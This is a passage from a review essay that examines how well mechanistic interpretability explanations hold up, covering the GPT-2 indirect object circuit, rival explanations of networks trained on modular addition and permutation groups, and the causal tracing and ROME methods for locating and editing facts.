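The indirect object circuit failed all three tests, although two artificial networks with known circuits passed them. Failing the equivalence test is not very surprising, since a circuit with 87% of the model's average preference will probably fall short on most prompts. The minimality result is more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness. This does not strictly contradict the original minimality result, which was about heads, but it does mean that the diagram included unnecessary connections.

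They also ran an easier test, in which the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A random circuit that large can still miss something vital. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found evidently includes much of what is vital, even though it falls well short of the ideal.

### When both names are repeated

The three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names occur twice, because step 2 discards both. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) used this limitation to test the circuit itself in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their "DoubleIO" prompts add a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives the drink. Their "TripleIO" prompts mention Mary a third time.

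| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

On DoubleIO prompts, the full model still favoured the right name, though less strongly, with a logit difference corresponding to odds of about 8 to 1. The circuit was supposed to explain the model's behaviour, and if it followed the stated algorithm it should have failed on these prompts. Instead, it did much better than the full model.

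Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. In the original sentences only John is repeated, so the circuit includes a route from the second "John" to the heads that detect duplicates, but none from a second "Mary". With everything outside the circuit ablated, those heads detect only John's repetition, so the S-inhibition heads suppress John and the circuit gives the right answer every time. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

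Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model itself uses on the new prompts. These contained all 26 of the original heads and no others. The DoubleIO circuit added only 10 connections to the original 110, and the TripleIO circuit added 20. With these connections, the circuits did worse at the task but behaved more like the model, recovering about 77% and 79% of its logit difference. It is still only partly clear what the model does when both names compete. It does better when Mary comes before John, and one previous token head tends to attend to whichever name came first, but Nainani and colleagues left the details to later work.

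This is the most useful of the re-analyses because it separates what the explanation got right from what it got wrong. The heads do roughly what their names suggest, even on sentences outside the set used to find them. The algorithm does not hold in general, because the model doesn't discard every repeated name. It seems to weigh several signals, only one of which was present in the original sentences.

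### Searching for the circuit again

All of this work started from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) asked how much the circuit would change if researchers repeated the search. They used automated methods, which estimate the importance of every connection and keep the top ones. They scored the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either, so scores range from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits.

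For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, circuits from freshly generated datasets had an average overlap of 0.88, and paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.89. Resampling the same dataset with replacement, a standard way to estimate sampling error, gave 0.67. This is below the 0.8 under resampling that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the method had a much larger effect. One way of estimating importance produced a circuit with 5 connections, while the typical circuit had 20. The two shared only one connection, an overlap of 0.042. Yet they performed about equally well, with outputs that differed from the full model's on 10% and 11% of prompts. Someone who ran only one of these methods would have no reason to suspect that the other gives such a different circuit.

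Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections exactly, without the usual approximations, a connection's importance still varied a lot from prompt to prompt. The approximations increased this variation. They add that unstable results don't prove there is no single correct circuit, since more data or better estimates might settle whether there is one. A separate question is whether several explanations can fit a network equally well even with unlimited data.

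### 15,840 ways to run one analysis

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) extends the problem from circuits to the statements people would make about them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions, and a circuit could be part of that documentation. The documentation would be of little use if a second competent analyst, with the same model and software, would have written an incompatible explanation.

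Mahale committed to an analysis plan before the main run. The plan had 18,480 specifications, each a combination of seven choices, including the ablation method, the metric, the corrupted prompts and the rule for setting circuit size. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the size rule. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim about whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how spread out it was.

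The main result is a flip rate, the probability that two different specifications lead to different statements. If $N$ specifications produce statements and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose four analysts reach claims A, A, B and C. Only one of the six pairs of analysts agrees, so the flip rate is 5/6. The formula gives the same answer, since 1 − 2/12 = 5/6.

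The flip rate for the indirect object task was 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour depends on a spread-out circuit in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers. The most effective single standardisation was using the same metric throughout, which reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more, because the flip rate fell to 27.1% in a separate analysis where Mahale let the metric vary but dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size. This is still above the 20% threshold set in advance, but most of the original 73.2% came from comparing large circuits with small ones.

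Mahale regards the early-layer and late-layer statements as contradictory. I think that's too strong, because the original circuit runs from duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3 to name movers in layers 9 and 10.

A small circuit that keeps only the last stage and a large one that includes the first could each describe part of the same mechanism. But either one, presented alone as a description of how the system works, would mislead a regulator.

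The study has other limits, most of which Mahale points out. It covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model had not been run when the paper appeared. More than half of the specifications dropped out. One metric lost 0.3% of its specifications and another lost 77.9%, so a single metric supplied about half of the surviving results. The searches were still finding something real, since among circuits of equal size, statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

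Many of these circuits also barely worked. About a third had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and accuracy rose from 51% to 95% as circuits got larger. If a correct answer means preferring the right one of two names, 51% is close to guessing, and few researchers would present such a circuit as an explanation. Excluding the tiny circuits would not remove the disagreement, because the statements still differed in 57% of pairs of circuits with 2,000 connections.

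### Different diagrams of one mechanism

The sequence-copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that different circuits need not mean different explanations, a pattern they call phantom specialization. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency gave different connections. They attribute this to models often having several routes for the same information. A search that removes whatever seems dispensable has to keep one of these routes, and small differences in the data determine which. If the same is true of the indirect object task, much of the variation that Méloux and colleagues and Mahale measured would be harmless.

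Mahale tested this objection by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should have made many of the same mistakes.

The two studies used different tasks, models and search methods, and the difference in search methods may matter most. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose settings that gave working circuits, which kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy in all but their smallest model. When they tried a method from the family that Mahale used, circuits of the same size kept only 2% to 15%. Some of Mahale's circuits may therefore disagree because they perform poorly, not because they describe rival mechanisms. Poor performance can't explain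 all the disagreement, however, since kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including those with high accuracy. Repeating Mahale's analysis with only the circuits that perform well, and testing whether their parts are interchangeable, would help to show whether they describe rival mechanisms.

Whether two circuits look alike also depends on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training had forced 75% of its weights to zero. The two models' lists of top attention heads overlapped heavily, but their connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. The overlap in heads also fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between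 equally scored heads at random. A fixed rule for ties can select the same heads in both models only because they occupy the same places in the list.

A claim about which heads matter is easier to reproduce than a claim about exactly how they connect, which helps to reconcile some of the results on indirect objects. Nainani and colleagues' circuits for three kinds of prompt share every head, while the median pair in Mahale's study shares 4% of its connections. The two studies also searched for circuits differently, which may explain some of the gap.

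### The four questions

Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads implement a three-step algorithm and account for most of the model's performance on this task. Their evidence did not fully support the algorithm, but they also reported the failed completeness test and the gaps in their account. Readers who remembered only the diagram and the 87% figure therefore had less excuse for overstating the result than the researchers did.

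Running the circuit on prompts that repeat both names changed the understanding of the circuit more than any other check. The original team could have done this in 2022, since they had already written such prompts, but they ran only the full model on them. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, and left this for future work.

Nainani and colleagues, a separate group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published the check two years after the original paper. The studies by Miller and colleagues and Shi and colleagues had appeared in the preceding few months. That a simple check appeared only after two years, and from outsiders, fits the incentives explanation. But leading machine learning conferences accepted several of these re-analyses, including those by Shi and colleagues and Méloux and colleagues, so checking this circuit earned some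 credit.

The roles of the main heads have held up, and so has the prediction that repeating both names would cause the model to make errors. Researchers still use the named heads as a reference point, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines why GPT-2 small gets some of these sentences wrong. The three-step algorithm still applies, but only as a description of sentences in which one name is repeated, and no exact list of connections has held up across methods.

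## Rival explanations of networks trained on group arithmetic

GPT-2 learned from ordinary text, so nobody knew in advance how it picks out an indirect object. Other researchers have studied small networks trained on a single mathematical task. They can run such a network on every possible input, and textbooks describe the mathematical structure it might use. If interpretability researchers can explain any network completely and correctly, they should be able to explain these.

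Much of this work begins with modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. For example, 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but took around 10,000 passes through the data to get the others right, a delay that researchers call grokking. The team said they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm it learned.

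The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, at an angle of $2\pi k/p$ times the number. Here $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It combines the two angles with the school identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

and its counterpart for sines. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, with $k = 1$, the score is $\cos(2\pi(7-c)/5)$:

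| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds up scores from five circles with different frequencies. The right answer scores 1 on all of them, while each wrong answer scores low on some.

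A formula built from these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing the five reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The explanation also allowed Nanda and colleagues to track the five frequencies during training, and they found that the general solution had been growing steadily well before test accuracy jumped.

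### The clock and the pizza

Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks could learn a different algorithm. They called the first algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. Modulo 5, the pairs that add up to 2 are 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 4, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to compute which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

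The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)|$. The Clock's score for the right answer is 1 for all three pairs, but the Pizza's is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.81 for 3 + 4, and 0.31 for 0 + 2. Numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where the slices meet and are hard to tell apart. Using several circles compensates for this. One Pizza network had 32.8% accuracy with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

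That network had fixed attention, so it could not use attention to multiply its inputs together, as the Clock requires. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, a researcher might have taken the Clock formula for a decent fit. Changing the network's width or attention strength could switch it sharply from one algorithm to the other, and some networks seemed to use several at once.

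Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, and analysed all the neurons for one frequency together. In both networks, the signals entering these neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their proof assumes that each neuron receives the sum of a wave that depends on $a$ and one that depends on $b$, and that the network treats the two inputs symmetrically. They report that hundreds of circuits meet these conditions.

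This result concerns the neurons' inputs. The two kinds of network still differ at the output, where the score for the right answer depends much more on the distance between $a$ and $b$ in the Pizza network than in the other.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), proposes a more abstract description that covers both. Each neuron narrows the answer to a cluster of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that the clusters have in common. A sufficiently abstract description will fit almost any network that works, but this one also predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the paper's experimental results matched this prediction.

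### Shuffling cards

Modular addition is one example of a group. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine to make another in the set, one does nothing, each can be undone, and the way you bracket a sequence of them doesn't change the result. The ways of shuffling three cards form a group with six members, one for each arrangement of the cards. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order of the swaps matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition.

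The dispute is mainly about networks trained on permutations of five cards. A network with one hidden layer takes two permutations and must output the result of applying one after the other. Five cards have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible ordered pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks multiply matrices. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, which makes the Clock a special case. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

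1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combined permutation.
3. For each candidate answer, multiply by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then add up the numbers on the diagonal.

With ordinary card-shuffling matrices, the diagonal sum counts the cards that end up back where they started. If the right answer is BCA, undoing BCA puts all three cards back and scores 3. Undoing BAC, ACB or CBA instead scores 1, and undoing ABC or CAB scores 0. The networks use irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones. For five cards, the most important one has 4 × 4 matrices and lowers every score by 1, so the ranking stays the same.

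The evidence looked strong. In the most closely studied network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number these two representations need. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that encoded the matrix product raised the loss, a measure of error, from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing evenly among 120 answers. However, the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the main set of neurons, and it remained unclear how neurons of this kind could multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

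Stander, Yu and colleagues copied this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the shuffles that leave the first card in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed member of the group gives a coset. In the three-card example, the cosets of this subgroup are the arrangements with A first, those with B first and those with C first.

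In the coset account, each neuron adds a number that depends on the first input to a number that depends on the second. The sum is zero exactly when the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset, such as the set of permutations that put B first. A nonzero sum rules that coset out, and enough of these results identify the permutation without matrix multiplication.

Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on permutations of five or six cards. The vast majority of neurons had an almost constant response within each coset of some subgroup. When the researchers removed the neurons that did not fit this pattern, 126 of the 128 five-card networks lost no accuracy. These neurons output zero whenever their total is negative, which discards half of the information about whether the two numbers cancel. If the coset account is right, outputting the absolute value of the total instead should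 help, and the loss did fall when the researchers made this change. They saw no reason why the matrix account would predict this, and they found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, which records only whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps.

### Why both papers passed review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the first paper in 2023 and the second in 2024. Lan and colleagues open their call for auditing with this dispute. Careful reviewers could have accepted both papers, because the two explanations make almost the same predictions about outputs. BCA and BAC match only in having B first, so they share one coset of the kind described above. The matrix account also gives BAC a score of 1 when the answer is BCA. In this example, counting shared cosets gives every candidate the same score as the diagonal sum.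 Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between the two, so the first paper's evidence from the logits supported both accounts.

Many of the ablations did not settle the dispute, because they showed that a certain pattern in the weights was essential, which both sides accepted. The two sides disagreed about how the neurons use that pattern, and neither paper fully explained it.

### The structure both had missed

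*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller answer. Three cards can be represented by the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every shuffle then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix that moves the corners onto one another. Wu and colleagues found that the networks had learned sets of points that, like these corners, are only rearranged by the matrices. For five cards, the simplest set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

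Each neuron tracks where an input sends one of these points, measured along a fixed direction. Shuffles that send the point to the same place form a coset and get the same response. A matrix from a single representation moves the point, so the same structure also gives the response the form that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed.

Wu and colleagues also worked out how the neurons combine. Let $g$ be what remains of a candidate answer after undoing both inputs, so that $g$ does nothing if the candidate is right. With $\rho(g)$ as its matrix, the candidate's score is

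$$-\sum_{b,b'} \big(b\cdot\rho(g)\,b'\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a\cdot(b-b')\big]$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ run over the corners, $a$ is the fixed direction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Pairs with $b = b'$ contribute nothing. In the triangle, the dot product of a corner with itself is 1, and with a different corner it is −½. For the right answer, every remaining pair therefore contributes +½ times its ReLU weight, the most it can. A wrong answer moves some corner onto another, and that pair contributes −1 times its weight instead. The right answer gets the highest score without the network computing the product of the two inputs' matrices.

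This explanation also solved a puzzle in the first paper. Two of the five-card representations have matrices of the same size, but networks learn one far more often than the other. The smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the common one and 10 for the rare one. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points, so the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set reproduces the order of how often networks learn them. Chughtai and colleagues had guessed that matrix size would matter, but it predicted the order poorly.

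Wu and colleagues also repeated the second paper's interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe. The results went in the same direction as before, so the interventions were weaker evidence for the coset account than they had seemed.

### From an explanation to a proof

They then used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and finds how far the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. It then calculates the most that the real network's logits could reduce this lead. If the ideal lead is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must get that input right. The share of inputs that pass this test is the proven minimum. The explanation applies in the same way to every input, so the program needs to check the idealised network on only one.

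The proof took 0.75 seconds, while the obvious alternative, running the real network on all 14,400 pairs, took 2.20. The time saved is unimportant. The proof is useful because a bad explanation gives a poor bound, however convincing it sounds.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five cards, and nearly all of them performed the task perfectly. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the explanation, for example because the direction $a$ varied between neurons. All 100 networks had both the representation pattern and the coset pattern, so no one could have used the earlier papers' main observations to tell which networks were not yet understood.

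The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues warn against reading this as a refutation, because they had to translate an informal explanation into a program, and their translation may have been too pessimistic. A good bound is still strong evidence for an explanation.

Theory has since supported part of the picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any finite group, an idealised form of training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if the matrices contain complex numbers). The weights also take the simple form that Wu and colleagues had found, in which a matrix moves one vector and the neuron measures the result along another. The theorem covers neurons that square their input and networks that see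 the whole table during training, so it does not strictly apply to the disputed networks. It also does not establish the coset pattern.

### When every explanation passes

In the permutation dispute, a third explanation could include what was right in the other two. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's tests guarantee a single explanation. They used networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

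The researchers first searched for circuits that gave the right output on their own, and found 85. They then labeled each neuron with a logical step that matched its activations, and found an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit. Next they worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when their values were changed. They tried two algorithms, which both matched perfectly and between them fitted the network in 159 ways.

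As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had a unique explanation under that search. Even preferring the simplest circuit left more than one candidate.

Some of these explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, which many readers would consider a minor disagreement. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so it rules out few explanations. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four logical functions at once, which suggests that fewer explanations fit more complex behaviour. It isn't known whether this would offset the effect of size in a language model.

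Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness matters if an explanation predicts and controls behaviour. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Both would count as understanding by the definition used here, so an explanation does not have to be unique.

The XOR circuits are a more troubling case because two of them can agree on every input but imply different results if someone deletes a neuron that only one of them includes. Wherever rival explanations disagree like this, an experiment can test them. Until someone runs it, a perfect score on the usual tests is no reason to trust one over the other. If no experiment could distinguish them, choosing between them would make no practical difference.

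### The four questions

Chughtai and colleagues claimed that networks trained on group arithmetic consistently compute by multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues claimed to have completely reverse-engineered the same kind of network, describing it as a set of coset circuits. Neither team had enough evidence about how the neurons work together to support its claim.

Researchers' understanding of these networks changed when they examined what individual neurons receive as input, and then exactly which combination of matrix entries each neuron uses. Both checks were possible from the start, since the networks are tiny and the first team had released its code. The accuracy proofs adapted a newer method, which Jason Gross, one of Wu's co-authors, had published with another group of colleagues in 2024.

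Outsiders made both checks, 10 and 20 months after the original paper, but relations were friendly. Chughtai discussed the project with the second team, and Nanda told them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

The evidence still supports the two patterns in the neurons, along with a fuller explanation that yields guarantees for about half of the networks tested. It does not support matrix multiplication as a description of what the neurons do, and it now casts doubt on the Clock even for the networks it is best known for explaining.

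This is one of the field's best examples of self-correction. Researchers challenged a recent result within a year, a leading conference published the challenge, and a third group found a single explanation for both sets of observations and for a puzzle that neither earlier group had solved. This case provides no evidence that researchers go unrewarded for checking each other's work.

This history is also a warning about the methods. Careful researchers had only one hidden layer to explain, could test every possible input and could draw on a century of mathematics, yet they published incompatible explanations, each supported by successful ablations. I find this warning more important, because good incentives only helped once someone had thought of a test that could distinguish the explanations. With a language model, nobody can test every possible input, and no textbook describes the structure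 to look for.

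## Where a language model stores facts

Another way to test an explanation of a language model is to use it to change the model. If researchers know where a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they should be able to replace "Seattle" with "Paris" there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one method for finding facts and another for changing them. The changes worked, and the team took this as confirmation that they had found where the facts were stored.

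### Tracing a fact

Causal tracing, a method for finding facts in a language model, is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. The clean prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The researcher adds noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which hides the subject and makes "Seattle" much less probable. The researcher then restores one clean activation at a time, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that activation carries information the answer depends on.

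In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one layer's state at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there.

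Meng and colleagues hypothesised from this that MLP blocks in the middle layers work as a memory. When the model reaches the end of a subject's name, these blocks retrieve what the model has learned about the subject, and attention later copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact

To test the hypothesis, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix $W$ in an MLP block as a lookup table, which turns a key representing the subject into a value representing its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key $k_*$ by averaging the block's activations at the end of "Space Needle" over many short texts. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it. Finally,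 it changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$. In the simplest case, where typical keys are spread evenly in all directions, the new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, while a key at right angles to $k_*$ still gets its old value. Real keys are spread unevenly, so ROME adjusts the formula using activations from Wikipedia text, which limits the damage to other facts.

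ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL made the new answer more probable than the old one in practically every case, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) inserted facts just as reliably but cut this figure to 40.4%. ROME's edits carried over best to new wordings when they were made at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues concluded that they had an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

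### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, got right. They traced each fact, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, and used ROME to edit it at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

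$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

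Taken alone, the last two figures exaggerate the failure. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the final one, so most of the variance probably came from that layer, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

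They concluded that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present while the model runs, which may not be the best place to change the model's output. They still credited tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject. To explain why edits succeed elsewhere, they suggested that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This resembles the original team's conjecture about the middle layers, but the edits also worked well outside that range. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

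### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) made the more specific claim that a few neurons express each fact. Turning these neurons up or down changed how strongly the model expressed that fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method of finding neurons to a grammatical choice rather than a fact, the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those".

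In the language model BERT, the search found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which often precedes a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. The search finds neurons for grammar about as easily as for facts, and in the same layers, so finding neurons for a fact is poor evidence that the model has a special store of knowledge.

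Niu and colleagues also tested ROME. After they used it to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer to "The capital of Canada is" but still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ROME changes a fact in one direction only. That warning does not cover another failure, in which an edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". The edit had attached the new answer to a particular word. Niu and colleagues still reject the conclusion that understanding a model may not help anyone edit it. They think editing needs a fuller account of the mechanism, one that includes attention.

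### A patch through an unused pathway

How could an edit work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a possible answer while studying a more precise kind of patching. Instead of replacing a component's whole activation, researchers can replace only the part that lies along one direction $v$:

$$\text{patched} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

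Here $v$ has length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activations from prompts A and B extend along it. Researchers often find $v$ by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that the patch changes the output in the desired way.

Makelov and colleagues illustrated the danger with a tiny network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units. The output is twice the value of unit 2 plus the value of unit 3. The table shows the result of patching from input 5 into input 1 along the diagonal between units 1 and 2.

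| | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1 after the patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1 (no effect on the output) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Unit 2 (normally always 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 3 (carries the input) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In the plane of the first two units, the two activations are (1, 0) and (5, 0). They differ by (4, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2), so the patch moves (1, 0) to (3, 2). Unit 2 now has a value it never takes in normal use, and the output becomes 5. Anyone who saw only the output would conclude that the diagonal carries the input, although unit 3 alone determines the output in the unpatched network. Copying both units in full would not have changed the output, because unit 2 would have stayed at 0.

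Something similar happened in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. DAS found a direction in an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had considered unimportant, and patching along it reduced the model's logit difference by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output lowered the reduction to 13.5%. Patching the whole block slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. But DAS can also find directions that the model uses. In the residual stream, patching along a learned direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, or 127.5% after a comparable removal.

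Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction. The matching interventions almost completely stopped working without the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. ROME can therefore succeed by activating an unused pathway, whether or not the layer held the fact, which would explain the results of Hase and colleagues. This may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer held the fact.

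### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended DAS, which several of them had helped to invent. They objected to the word "illusion", arguing that these directions are real properties of the network that a good method should discover. They also argued that the test for illusions rejects correct explanations. In the toy network, raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even unit 3 has a part that cannot affect the output. When they removed this part, the patch produced 1.8 instead of 5.

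That number depends on how the test is scaled. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole line that the remaining part spans. This means rescaling that part to length 1, which gives 5. The misleading diagonal then passes too, because both directions reduce to the same line. The toy network is too simple to settle whether the test works. GPT-2 small is a better place to try it, and the test did distinguish between the two learned directions there.

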